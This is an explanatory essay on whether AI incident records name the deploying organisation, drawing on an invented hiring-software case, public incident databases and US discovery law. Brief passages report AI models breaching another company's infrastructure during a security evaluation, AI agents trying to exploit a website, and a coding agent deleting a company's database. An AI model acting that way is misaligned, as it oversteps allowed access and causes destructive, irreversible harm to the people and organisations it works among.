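# Anonymity of deployers and what AI failure records can teach

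## What is an AI failure record, and whose name can it hold?

An AI failure record is any stored account of an artificial intelligence system going wrong, such as an entry in a public database, a file at a regulator's office or a ticket in a company's own fault log. People keep these records, as airlines and hospitals keep theirs, so that readers can try to prevent the next failure or make someone answer for the last one. A record may name the deployer (the organisation that was using the system), reveal the name only to the body that collects the reports, or omit it altogether. People who favour confidentiality expect it to bring in more reports and franker ones. Those who favour naming reply that outsiders cannot otherwise hold the deployer to account or see whether it has failed in the same way before.

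### One failure, three versions

In an invented case, Ashdene Parcels, a delivery company with 9,000 staff, sorts job applications with Quillmere Screen, a program it buys from the software firm Quillmere. In March Quillmere sends out an update that makes the program mark down any CV whose earliest job began before 1995, and most applicants over fifty stop reaching the interview stage. Nobody at Ashdene notices until late May, when a recruiter wonders why so few experienced drivers are getting through and runs some rejected drivers' CVs through the old version, which passes them. By then the program has wrongly rejected 410 people.

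A named record of this failure, open to any reader, might run:

> Between 3 March and 29 May, Ashdene Parcels screened applicants for driving and warehouse jobs with Quillmere Screen 4.2. After an update the program marked down CVs whose earliest job began before 1995. It wrongly rejected 410 people, most of them over fifty. Ashdene has gone back to version 4.1.

With a confidential record, the body that receives the report keeps all of that on file, along with the recruiter's phone number, and publishes something thinner:

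> For about three months after a software update, a large transport employer's CV-screening program marked down applicants with long work histories. It wrongly rejected several hundred people, most of them over fifty. The employer has gone back to the earlier version.

An anonymous record starts as a message in a web form, with no sender:

> A CV-screening program at a big employer turned down older applicants for three months this spring after an update. It seemed to be counting the years since each applicant's first job.

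The confidential and anonymous versions look much alike to the public. But the recipient of a confidential report can call the recruiter to ask which update it was and how she found the fault, while the recipient of an anonymous one has only the two sentences.

| Reader | Named | Confidential | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival company | The fault, the product and the competitor that had it | The fault, and that it struck a company in the same industry | The fault, if the sender described it well |
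| Regulator | Whom to investigate | Whom to investigate, but only if the regulator receives the full file | That some employer has a problem |
| Rejected applicant | That Ashdene's program may have turned them down wrongly | That such failures happen, with no sign that this one touched them | Much the same, in less detail |
| Researcher | The cause, and whether Ashdene or Quillmere Screen turns up in other records | The cause and the industry, with no way to spot a repeat | One more case of age bias, possibly a duplicate of another |

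The rival loses the least when a record omits names, because it mainly needs to know the fault. A rival that runs Quillmere Screen itself also badly wants the product's name, though it can do without Ashdene's. The applicant loses the most, because a 56-year-old driver who got a form rejection in April has no reason to connect it with "a large transport employer".

What a regulator learns from a confidential record depends on who receives it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe the best-known arrangement in which the recipient is separate from the regulator. US aviation staff can report to the space agency NASA, which has no power over airlines and removes identifying details. Under a scheme like that, a regulator would mostly read the version without those details, like everyone else.

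### Five identities

Calling a record "anonymous" doesn't specify whose identity is withheld. The Ashdene record could hold at least five identities: the person reporting (the recruiter), the deployer (Ashdene), the provider (Quillmere), the product (Quillmere Screen 4.2) and the people harmed (the 410 applicants). Each can be public, confidential or absent, independently of the others.

When writers on incident reporting discuss anonymity, they usually mean the reporter's. Wei and Heim call a system open if everyone who receives the incident information also learns who reported it, confidential if only some trusted parties learn that, and anonymous if nobody but the reporter knows. The same scale works for the other four identities. Wei and Heim also use "de-identified" to mean anonymous, but the distinction is useful here. De-identification means removing names and identifying details from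 a report before sharing it, and whoever removes them may well keep the original.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a standard form for AI incidents that covers the person reporting, the organisations behind the system and the people harmed. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the form's 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory. Information about the submitter is mandatory, while the product's name and version and the organisation behind it are optional. A single field covers whoever "developed and/or deployed" the system, so an entry listing two companies would not show which one did what. The people harmed appear only by category, such as workers, consumers or children. A complete report can therefore leave out the deployer but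 not the submitter, although countries that adopt the form may make more fields mandatory.

Even if the recruiter skips the question about organisations, whoever receives her form will know the deployer, because the submitter's details include an affiliation and hers is Ashdene.

### Provider and deployer

A provider builds an AI system, or puts it on the market or into service under its own name. "Provider" is the term in EU law; the term in US state laws is "developer". A deployer uses the system in its own work. Quillmere is the provider here and Ashdene the deployer, but one company can be both. Ashdene would have been both if its own engineers had written the program for its recruiters, and so would an AI company that screened its applicants with its own model. More than two companies can also be involved, for instance if Quillmere had built its program on a third firm's language model.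 Wei and Heim observe that most developers of general-purpose models currently also run the services people use to access them, and they expect more intermediaries that draw on several developers' models.

Naming the product while withholding the deployer's name is a workable compromise for bought software, but it hardly works for software that a company makes for itself. If Quillmere Screen had 600 customers, a public record could name the product and its provider and reveal very little about Ashdene. A company that builds its own program is both provider and deployer, so naming the provider identifies the deployer, and the product's name probably leads to it as well.

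### Protecting the employee, protecting the company

The recruiter and Ashdene have different reasons to fear the record. She may worry that her manager will blame her for the three months when nobody noticed the failure, or will resent the trouble. Ashdene has to think about claims from 410 people, an investigation, and how its customers and competitors will react.

Arguments for confidentiality often begin with the employee. In the World Health Organization's *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems*, Leape and Abookire (2005) make safety for the reporter one of four core principles: "Individuals who report incidents must not be punished". WHO's later *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) likewise ties reporting by front-line staff to protection from blame and retribution. Both statements concern individuals such as nurses and doctors,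 so whether to withhold the hospital's name needs a separate argument.

A scheme can offer one of these protections without the other. It could hide the recruiter and name Ashdene, as a newspaper does when it prints a tip. Wei and Heim think that anonymity for reporters can be warranted when the aim is accountability and the reporter had no part in causing the harm. A scheme could also do the reverse, so that the recipient knows Ashdene's compliance officer signed the report but the public never learns the company's name.

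In a small team, naming the company can also identify the employee who reported the failure. If Ashdene employs six recruiters and only one of them had access to the old version, publishing the company's name lets her manager work out who reported it. Withholding the company's name therefore protects the employee. This reasoning is much weaker when the company files the report itself, because no individual is exposed, or at least not in the same way.

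### Incident, near miss and hazard

The OECD's definitions turn on whether harm has actually happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health, which includes mental health;
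- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which includes financial loss.

An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead" to such harm. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, counts as a hazard.

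Ashdene's failure is an incident of the third kind wherever the law forbids age discrimination in hiring. The word "indirectly" matters because the program didn't hire or refuse anyone itself. It sorted the applications, and the recruiters read only those it passed. The European Commission's 2025 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which concerns the EU's duty to report serious incidents, includes a similar case in which a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity and the employer pursues only the remaining applications. If the recruiter had tested the update on last year's CVs before switching it on, and caught the fault, Ashdene would have had a near miss. If another Quillmere customer has installed version 4.2 but not yet used it, that customer has a hazard and no event to report.

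The phrase "series of events" is included because smaller incidents may accumulate into a serious one, as Perset and Aranda explain. A wrong rejection that looks like bad luck on its own looks like discrimination when it is one of 410, but someone has to be able to connect the cases. That is fairly easy inside one company's logs and much harder across separate records with no names on them.

Not everyone uses these words as the OECD does. Wei and Heim count a near miss as an incident and call the conditions that come before one "issues". The glossary of the WHO's 2020 guidance defines a near miss as an incident that did not reach the patient. Two bodies could therefore count the same events and publish very different numbers of "incidents". In what follows, an incident is an event in which harm occurred.

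### What a record is for

Wei and Heim sort reporting systems by two main goals, learning and accountability. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* adds early warning, and also lists corrective measures and public trust. People harmed by a failure also have an interest in redress. The names a record needs depend on its purpose, and some purposes require hardly any.

Learning from a failure depends mostly on knowing how it happened. Leape and Abookire give the example of a hospital where someone connects oxygen tubing to an intravenous line by mistake. On its own, the hospital might decide to label all its tubing, which they consider a weak and cumbersome remedy. If the case is combined with similar ones from elsewhere, the common cause becomes visible, and manufacturers can make connectors that do not fit each other without knowing the hospital's name. Similarly, other employers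 can learn from Ashdene's failure that they should test each update on old applications. They do need an accurate account of what happened, which is a reason to prefer confidential reports to anonymous ones. According to Wei and Heim, anonymous reports can make follow-up investigation difficult or impossible. To find out whether the same company keeps failing, an analyst also needs a label for the company that stays the same from record to record, though it can be just a code number.

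The product's name is the important one for early warning. Quillmere's other customers need to know quickly that version 4.2 is faulty. Leape and Abookire credit a medication-safety institute with some of the first warnings about deaths from accidental injections of concentrated potassium chloride. Such a warning has to name the substance, but a list of the hospitals involved would add little.

Accountability is hard to achieve without the deployer's name. Wei and Heim define this goal as holding actors responsible for past harm through penalties or corrective action, or deterring careless behaviour in future. A regulator can penalise Ashdene without the public knowing, so a confidential record is enough for that purpose if the regulator gets the full file. Customers, journalists and job applicants can put pressure on Ashdene only if its name is public. The provider's name may matter just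 as much, since Quillmere wrote the faulty update.

Redress requires the information to reach 410 particular people, few of whom are likely to browse incident databases. Publishing Ashdene's name might reach some of them. A regulator that knew Ashdene was the deployer could reach more by making it write to everyone on its list of rejected applicants, without adding their names to the record. Neither is possible if the report keeps the deployer anonymous.

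A single record could in principle serve all four purposes, but Wei and Heim note that systems pursuing both learning and accountability are rare in practice because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary. For Ashdene, that might mean a confidential channel for the recruiter to explain the fault and another channel, to a regulator, for a 56-year-old driver to complain about a rejection that made no sense.

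## What do the public AI incident databases contain?

Outsiders write most public records of AI failures, working mainly from news stories. The best-known collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Ashdene's failure would reach them only if somebody talked to a journalist or went to court, or if the company published a notice. By then Ashdene's name would probably be public, so the people who run these databases rarely have to decide whether to withhold a deployer's name.

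### How entries get in

Sean McGregor started AIID in late 2018, modelling it on aviation's accident archives, and it opened to the public in November 2020. A small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit a report of an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. Human editors then decide whether the report describes a new incident or belongs with one already on file. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-wrote, reports 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in failures they have read about in an article rather than searching for them.

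In mid-November 2026, AIID's newest incident was number 1828. The total is slightly lower because editors sometimes downgrade old entries. For example, number 85, about an op-ed that a language model wrote for the *Guardian*, is now classed as an "issue". AIID is adding incidents faster than before. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 108 new incident numbers for the three months to January 2026, and Atherton's roundup for May to July reported 148.

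The OECD monitor draws on news coverage rather than submissions. It takes clusters of articles about the same event from the news service Event Registry, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the software looks for related articles only within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns months later as a lawsuit can be recorded as a second incident. In spring 2026 the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By about 10 November the OECD put the combined total at roughly 18,935.

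Like AIID, AIAAIC takes cases from the public, has editors review them, and draws mostly on general and trade news. Its size is easiest to estimate from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which merged all three collections in September 2026. The merged set covers events since 2016, with the OECD's entries checked for actual harm and duplicates removed. Of its 9,001 incidents, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone and 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC combined. AIID's incident numbers hadn't yet reached 1828, so AIAAIC must have supplied at least 1,000 incidents that AIID lacked.

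### One entry, field by field

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) concerns a July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | "OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation" |
| Incident date | 11 July 2026, which the editor inferred from Hugging Face's account |
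| Alleged developer | OpenAI, plus two general labels, one for developers of language models and one for developers of AI agents |
| Alleged deployer | OpenAI, plus a general label for deployers of AI agents |
| Alleged harmed parties | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Implicated systems | Eight, including GPT-5.6 Sol, an unidentified unreleased model and Hugging Face's own infrastructure |
| Editor's notes | Six dated steps, from early July to 25 September |
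| Source reports | Twelve: eight news articles, three company posts and a technical reconstruction by outside researchers |
| Responses | The three company posts |
| Variants (similar later events) | None |

AIID describes every party as "alleged" because its editors compile published accounts and don't investigate incidents themselves. Where the accounts leave a gap, as with the date, the editors infer the answer and say so in the notes. In AIID's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), McGregor defended keeping several reports for each incident because people often disagree about how to characterise it. The reports' varied wording also makes the incident easier to find in a search.

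The entry has no field for the cause, so readers have to look for it in the twelve reports. This entry has an unusual amount of source material because both companies published their own accounts. The average AIID incident had about five reports in early 2025, and some had only one.

### How many deployers are unknown?

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) sorts the 962 incidents in AIID on 10 March 2025 by whether the developer and the deployer were known. Both were known in 71.5% of incidents, only one in 19.1%, and neither in 9.4%. The deployer was therefore unknown in 9.4% to 28.5% of incidents, or between 90 and 274 cases.

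A more exact figure would depend on what counts as a name. The AI Incident Database's editors have filled the deployer field with *Unknown*, *Unknown actor*, *Malicious actors*, "scammers" and "hackers", so a search for "unknown" alone would miss many cases. They also entered *Software developers* for a person whose coding agent wiped a live database. When Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models label the same incidents, the models agreed less about who the deployer was than about who the provider was. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored between 0.66 and 0.84 for deployers over three runs, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 for providers.

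Few of the unknown deployers are companies. Four out of five of the incidents in which Richards and colleagues found neither party known involved a deepfake, typically one shared on social media under a pseudonym. The merged data of Allmendinger and colleagues show the same pattern on a larger scale, with no organisation named as the system's provider or deployer in 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of malicious use. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which is built on AIID, lists the developer as unknown in almost half of all incidents. That is well above what the 2025 figures allow, perhaps because AIID has since added many more scams by people who never reveal which software they used.

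Occasionally an entry doesn't name the company that deployed the system. Incident 194, which rests on a single report, concerns an "unnamed Australian telecommunications company" whose fault-handling bot kept sending technicians out by mistake, allegedly costing millions. In Incident 35, a personnel system terminated an employee and locked him out of the building. The entry has 20 reports and names the man, Ibrahim Diallo, but not his employer. An entry can also leave out the AI provider. In Incident 1828, the research group Epoch AI reported that AI agents from the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs had tried to exploit its website. Epoch AI withheld the names of the models and their developers because it hadn't verified which were involved.

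AIID contains few corporate failures with an anonymous deployer, since most companies that avoid publicity never appear in it. There are too few to compare with the named cases and work out how much information is lost when a record omits the deployer's name.

### What the news lets through

Mengesha and colleagues describe six successive filters that a failure must pass to enter a database. In Ashdene's case, the recruiter would have to detect the harm, recognize that the program caused it rather than a weak batch of applicants, and make a record that survives. Someone would then have to disclose the failure, a contributor or the OECD's software would have to find the story, and the story would have to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through half of the failures that reached it, an invented and probably generous figure, one in 64 would enter the database.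 Tools that only a company's own staff use tend to be filtered out early, though the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* label includes a few, such as an experimental hiring tool at Amazon that reportedly marked down women.

Sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English speakers reach the databases most easily. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral. They contrast it with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children from all three databases, found a similar bias. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event with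 a date, and every account in the sample came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from the child.

Famous companies also appear often. Richards and colleagues listed 16 big technology companies and found that one of them was the developer or deployer in 35% of AIID's incidents. Some of this must reflect real exposure, since a company with billions of users has more chances to harm somebody. But reporters also have more reason to write about Google than about a regional parcel firm, and the data can't separate the two effects.

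The habits of a few contributors also affect what the databases contain. Seven incidents involve police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. Richards and colleagues warn that this cluster may reflect the interests of the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. One prolific submitter told them about searching for articles on an incident only until new ones added nothing or time ran out.

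The counts also change as news interest changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, says that growing public attention to AI brings more reports to AIID, while failures that have become routine stop being news. The paper's guess is that the second effect is much larger, so that AIID increasingly undercounts incidents. The OECD says of its own monitor that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

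### Who responds after a harm?

Critics of AIID have long complained that press reports contain too little technical detail to help engineers avoid the same mistake, so the editors asked companies for more. Since early 2023 they have tagged "responses", which are official public statements from a system's alleged developer or deployer, hoping these would explain what went wrong.

Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports spread over 48 incidents and read all 638 reports attached to those incidents. Only five of the 163 met AIID's own definition of the tag. Microsoft published a blog post about its chatbot Tay, which had begun posting racist messages within a day of its launch. A security firm issued a report after its robot ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Google admitted that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images, including racially diverse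 Nazis. The companies promised to improve but didn't explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

Many of the other tagged reports quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist or regulator, often by blaming someone else. For example, after a sepsis-prediction program made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer pointed out that customers could tailor the model. The remaining reports recorded what victims, parents, schools and legislators did.

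Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party does not make a response more likely. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. Incidents in which one organisation built and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with responses.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because it rests on only 48 incidents and "response" covers different things in the two groups. When nobody knows who made a deepfake, no company can respond, so all the responses come from other people. In Westfield, New Jersey, pupils circulated AI-generated nude images of girls at their high school. The entry's 21 responses include parents organising, police investigating, and members of Congress reintroducing a bill. These responses show how angry people were, but they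 aren't evidence that anonymity produces accountability.

The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that publicity alone seldom gets a company to explain an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in company filings. They checked the filings from before and after each of 1,901 incidents at companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The company itself had reported the incident in 33 cases, or 1.7%.

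Legal pressure worked better. Among the incidents that drew a response, Richards and colleagues found seven in which a big technology company had harmed users of its own system. In three of those, the authorities used existing laws, such as those on trade or data, to hold the company to account. In Detroit, police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Who was harmed may also matter, though the evidence is only a handful of cases. Microsoft wrote a blog post when its chatbot offended users, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when another incident harmed an organisation.

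### What the records have taught

The databases are good at showing when the same kind of failure keeps happening. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes in AIID and 44 scams, nearly all of which used deepfakes. They also found repeated cases of public bodies, often police forces, harming people with systems they had bought. Several of the Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles, and one article in the collection noted that the crash it covered was the third of this kind with the Autopilot driver-assistance feature on. Earlier research had found that people usually blame the driver, but this article asked why Tesla was allowed to offer a system it admitted was unfinished. Nobody could have linked the three crashes if the reports had described the car only as "an electric vehicle from a large manufacturer".

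AIID also records "variants", which are events with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident. Editors list variants under the original entry and don't require press coverage for them, so in principle the database can include events the news didn't cover. Matching new reports to existing incidents by hand takes work, so *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that finds the incidents most similar to a new report.

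The databases have also led to classification schemes. MIT's tracker uses a language model to assign each incident in AIID's reports a type of risk, rate its severity across ten categories of harm and suggest possible causes. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* have used the results. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies what people do after an AI failure, using 9,705 news articles. According to McGregor, the AIID team also helped lay the foundations for the OECD's 29-field reporting form.

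### Rates, causes and near misses

A failure rate needs a denominator, such as the number of times people used a system, and incident databases don't have one. Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading bare counts can be, using the example of chatbots that encourage users' thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose from two to 12 in AIID and from eight to 77 in a sample from the OECD monitor. Most of the OECD entries were duplicates or general articles about the problem. Removing them left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

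They then estimated the underlying numbers from OpenAI's published figures and web traffic data. By their estimate, US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million. In 2025 the figures were 12 million and 4 million. Bad responses therefore rose by two-thirds in total but fell from 60% of such conversations to 33%. The estimate is rough because it assumes that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and after allowing for error they gave only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. Still, a reader who concluded from the raw counts that chatbots were getting more dangerous per conversation would probably be wrong.

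The databases contain little about causes because journalists don't have the logs. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases lack records of what the system did, details of how it was built, and information about the tools it could use. Without these, an analyst can do little more than label the failure. One analysis attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", which gives an engineer very little to fix. Public sources can support a deeper account when they include official investigations. Richards and colleagues cite a study of the first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash. It was able to identify 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural, because transport regulators had published their investigations.

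The databases contain few near misses, although AIID accepts them and the OECD monitor lists thousands of hazards. Many of those hazards are warnings. In September 2026, for example, one of the monitor's newest items was a speech by China's spy chief about AI and national security. If Ashdene's failure had been only a near miss, no outsider would have heard about it.

The databases are also slow to list harms. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the start of a harm and the date under which a database listed it, where both dates were known. With a delay of that length, Quillmere's other customers would have had about four more months of bad rejections before they could read the warning.

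AIID's editors concede most of this. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) accepts that a collection of incidents can prevent repeats only as well as its metadata allows, and discusses how hard it is to decide what counts as an incident. An earlier plan to have safety experts add their best guesses about technical causes had produced nothing by March 2025. Mengesha and colleagues defend the counts as a minimum, arguing that true harm can't be lower than what is already on record. That is fair, but a minimum of three cases does little to constrain an estimate of 4 million conversations, and they acknowledge that the minimum usually has little effect on their results.

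McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would add their own records, which would identify causes that the press can't. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that eight years later this has not happened as he hoped, and he attributes the companies' silence largely to their fear of being sued.

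## Why do organisations keep AI failures private?

A deployer has reasons to stay quiet even if nobody is likely to sue. Suppose Ashdene's directors learn in June about the 410 rejected applicants, and someone proposes sending AIID a full account. Most of the benefit would go to other people. Quillmere's other customers could stop using version 4.2, and the rejected drivers could reapply or claim compensation. Ashdene has already gone back to version 4.1, so it would learn nothing from its own report. It would benefit from other employers' reports, but it can read those whether or not it publishes its own. The harm from publishing would be immediate and would fall only on Ashdene.

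*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better where reporters share an interest in reporting, or where they get safe harbours or other incentives. Sometimes deployers already have that interest. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, a small software firm, spoke publicly about an AI coding agent that had deleted the company's database. Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law* reports that the founder blamed "systemic failures" and that PocketOS recovered its data from backups. Speaking publicly is much easier for a deployer that was also a victim of the failure, as PocketOS was, than for one like Ashdene, whose victims are 410 other people.

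### What a report would cost Ashdene

The most obvious risk of disclosure is lawsuits. The applicants could sue for age discrimination, and their lawyers would know from a published figure of 410 how many clients to look for. Regulators might also investigate, since the employer may have broken discrimination or data-protection law. CV screening isn't a prohibited practice under the EU AI Act, so it wouldn't attract the Act's highest fines, which are up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

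An organisation that makes an AI failure public may lose customers and job applicants. There is some evidence for this in medicine. *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (Schwartz, 2013) cites research showing that doctors see fewer patients after a large malpractice claim against them is resolved.

A useful account of the cause might also reveal how Ashdene ranks applicants, which it may consider a trade secret, or how Quillmere's program scores them, which Ashdene's contract may forbid it to publish. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that providers can change a system without telling the companies that use it, so Ashdene may need Quillmere's help to learn the cause. It is unclear how often contracts and trade secrets stop deployers from reporting, and there is far more evidence about lawsuits.

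Security is a stronger reason to keep some failures private than others. An applicant who read about Ashdene's fault could get round it by leaving out any job before 1995, which would do little harm. If a chatbot had a fault that let strangers extract customers' addresses, publishing it before a repair would be reckless. But this justifies delaying the report only until the fault is repaired.

Company filings suggest that deployers disclose less about AI risks than providers do. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about the relevant type of AI risk before an incident. Companies had done so in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, but in only 24% where they just deployed it. This gap doesn't prove concealment, because deployers may think a general warning about defective products covers AI, and US securities law requires companies to disclose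 only what matters to investors. Wrongly rejecting 410 drivers could be disastrous for the drivers but have too little effect on the company's finances to require disclosure.

### How an internal analysis becomes evidence

Discovery is the stage of a US civil lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Suppose Ashdene's recruiter writes to her manager: "We switched on 4.2 without testing it on old applications. A test would have taken an afternoon." Other employers could learn more from those two sentences than from anything else in the file, but they are also the sentences a lawyer for the rejected drivers would most like to read to a jury.

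If the drivers sued in a US court, their lawyers would ask for every document about the update. Ashdene would have to hand over the memo unless it could claim a legal protection. If Ashdene refused, the lawyers could ask a judge to order it to comply and could question the recruiter under oath in the meantime.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how the bank Capital One tried to keep its investigation confidential after a hacker stole data on 100 million of its customers in 2019. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report set out a timeline, explained which defences had failed and recommended repairs.

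Customers sued Capital One and asked for Mandiant's report on the data breach. When the bank refused, they asked the court to compel it. *District Court Affirms Need to Turn Over Data Breach Report* reports that a magistrate judge ruled for the customers on 26 May 2020, and that a district judge upheld the order in June after Capital One objected. The bank had failed to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if no lawsuit had been expected. It already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and it had given the report to technical staff and managers.

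Capital One had relied on work-product protection, which covers documents that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A court can override it if the other side has a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get an equivalent. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including communications with experts who help the lawyer give that advice. Neither protects the underlying facts. Ashdene's lawyer could probably keep her own advice about the update out of court, but not the date of the update, the program's logs or the fact that nobody tested it.

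Courts give routine work little protection from disclosure. When the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold security audits done before a breach, the court called them normal business functions and ordered the company to produce them, although lawyers had supervised the work. A court would probably treat Ashdene's regular tests of its hiring software the same way.

A company that reports an AI failure may lose attorney-client privilege over documents it shares with outsiders. US courts disagree about whether sharing them with a regulator waives the privilege. Congress has removed this risk for some cybersecurity reports, but a company that sends its lawyer's analysis to an AI incident database has no such assurance.

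In the Capital One case, the magistrate found the data breach investigation report not privileged but refused to order production of other materials related to it, according to JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation Report Not Privileged*. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* cites decisions in which courts were more willing to protect an investigation that had both legal and business purposes. A company therefore can't know when it starts writing a report whether a court will later make it hand the report over.

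### What companies stop writing down

Schwarcz and colleagues studied how lawyers respond to this uncertainty. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half usually told them not to. One estimated that three-quarters of investigations produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at most a quarter did afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than one time in twenty, because writing one would mean listing everything the client had got wrong.

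Lawyers also edited the reports that did get written. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. Several tried to keep recommendations out, because if a company adopted only three of nine and then suffered another breach, plaintiffs could use the report to show what it had neglected.

The lack of a written report also hurts the companies, because their engineers can't check a year later whether they made the repairs and find it harder to ask managers for money. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so the records contain the least detail about the worst failures.

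The interviews can't establish how common these practices are. Schwarcz and colleagues found some participants through recommendations and didn't interview companies' in-house lawyers. Some interviewees also suspected that law firms specialising in breaches exaggerate the importance of privilege to stay in charge. But the lawyers were describing their own habits and had no obvious reason to invent them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sees no reason to think AI will be immune from the same problem.

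### McGregor's argument

McGregor argues that the threat is now spreading to AI through product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. Suits against OpenAI and a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI are further signs of this spread. Plaintiffs have to prove harm, and an incident record describes harm by definition, so the companies that understand their failures best have the most reason not to document them.

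The argument applies most directly to providers like Quillmere. A deployer such as Ashdene is more likely to face a discrimination claim, though its documents are just as open to discovery. The distinction between providers and deployers is less clear in Europe. My Construction Expert's *AI Product Liability* explains that the EU's revised product liability directive treats AI systems as products and also covers companies that substantially modify them. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 2026.

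According to McGregor, many companies keep track of their failures through what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes about flaws in a model. These serve some of the purposes of an incident record without describing anything as a harm. He recommends that companies also collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, in a way that doesn't add to their liability. At Ashdene, the recruiter might file a ticket saying that version 4.2 ranks experienced drivers lower than 4.1 did. A lawyer would look into it with the engineers and issue a rule that every update must be run on last year's applications before it is switched on.

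This would help the next applicants, but a bug report is an ordinary business record, so changing the label from "incident" to "bug" won't keep it out of court. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, who defend companies in such cases, describe AI lawsuits in which discovery has already brought out product testing data, internal design debates and early drafts of safety warnings. Unlike the record it replaces, the bug report also leaves out the 410 people and their ages, so a researcher who obtained it might mistake the failure for a minor ranking error.

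The other weakness is that this arrangement puts lawyers between the investigators and the engineers, which Schwarcz and colleagues found damaging. McGregor wants lawyers to pass the lessons on, but the lawyers in those interviews often held them back, and he acknowledges that the arrangement needs careful design. One option is to write two reports, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *District Court Finds Cybersecurity Forensics Report Is Not Protected Work Product* recommends for data breaches. A report containing only the facts can go to engineers and regulators, while a second report with opinions about cause goes only to the lawyers. Unfortunately, engineers at other companies most need the opinions about cause.

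### The case for liability

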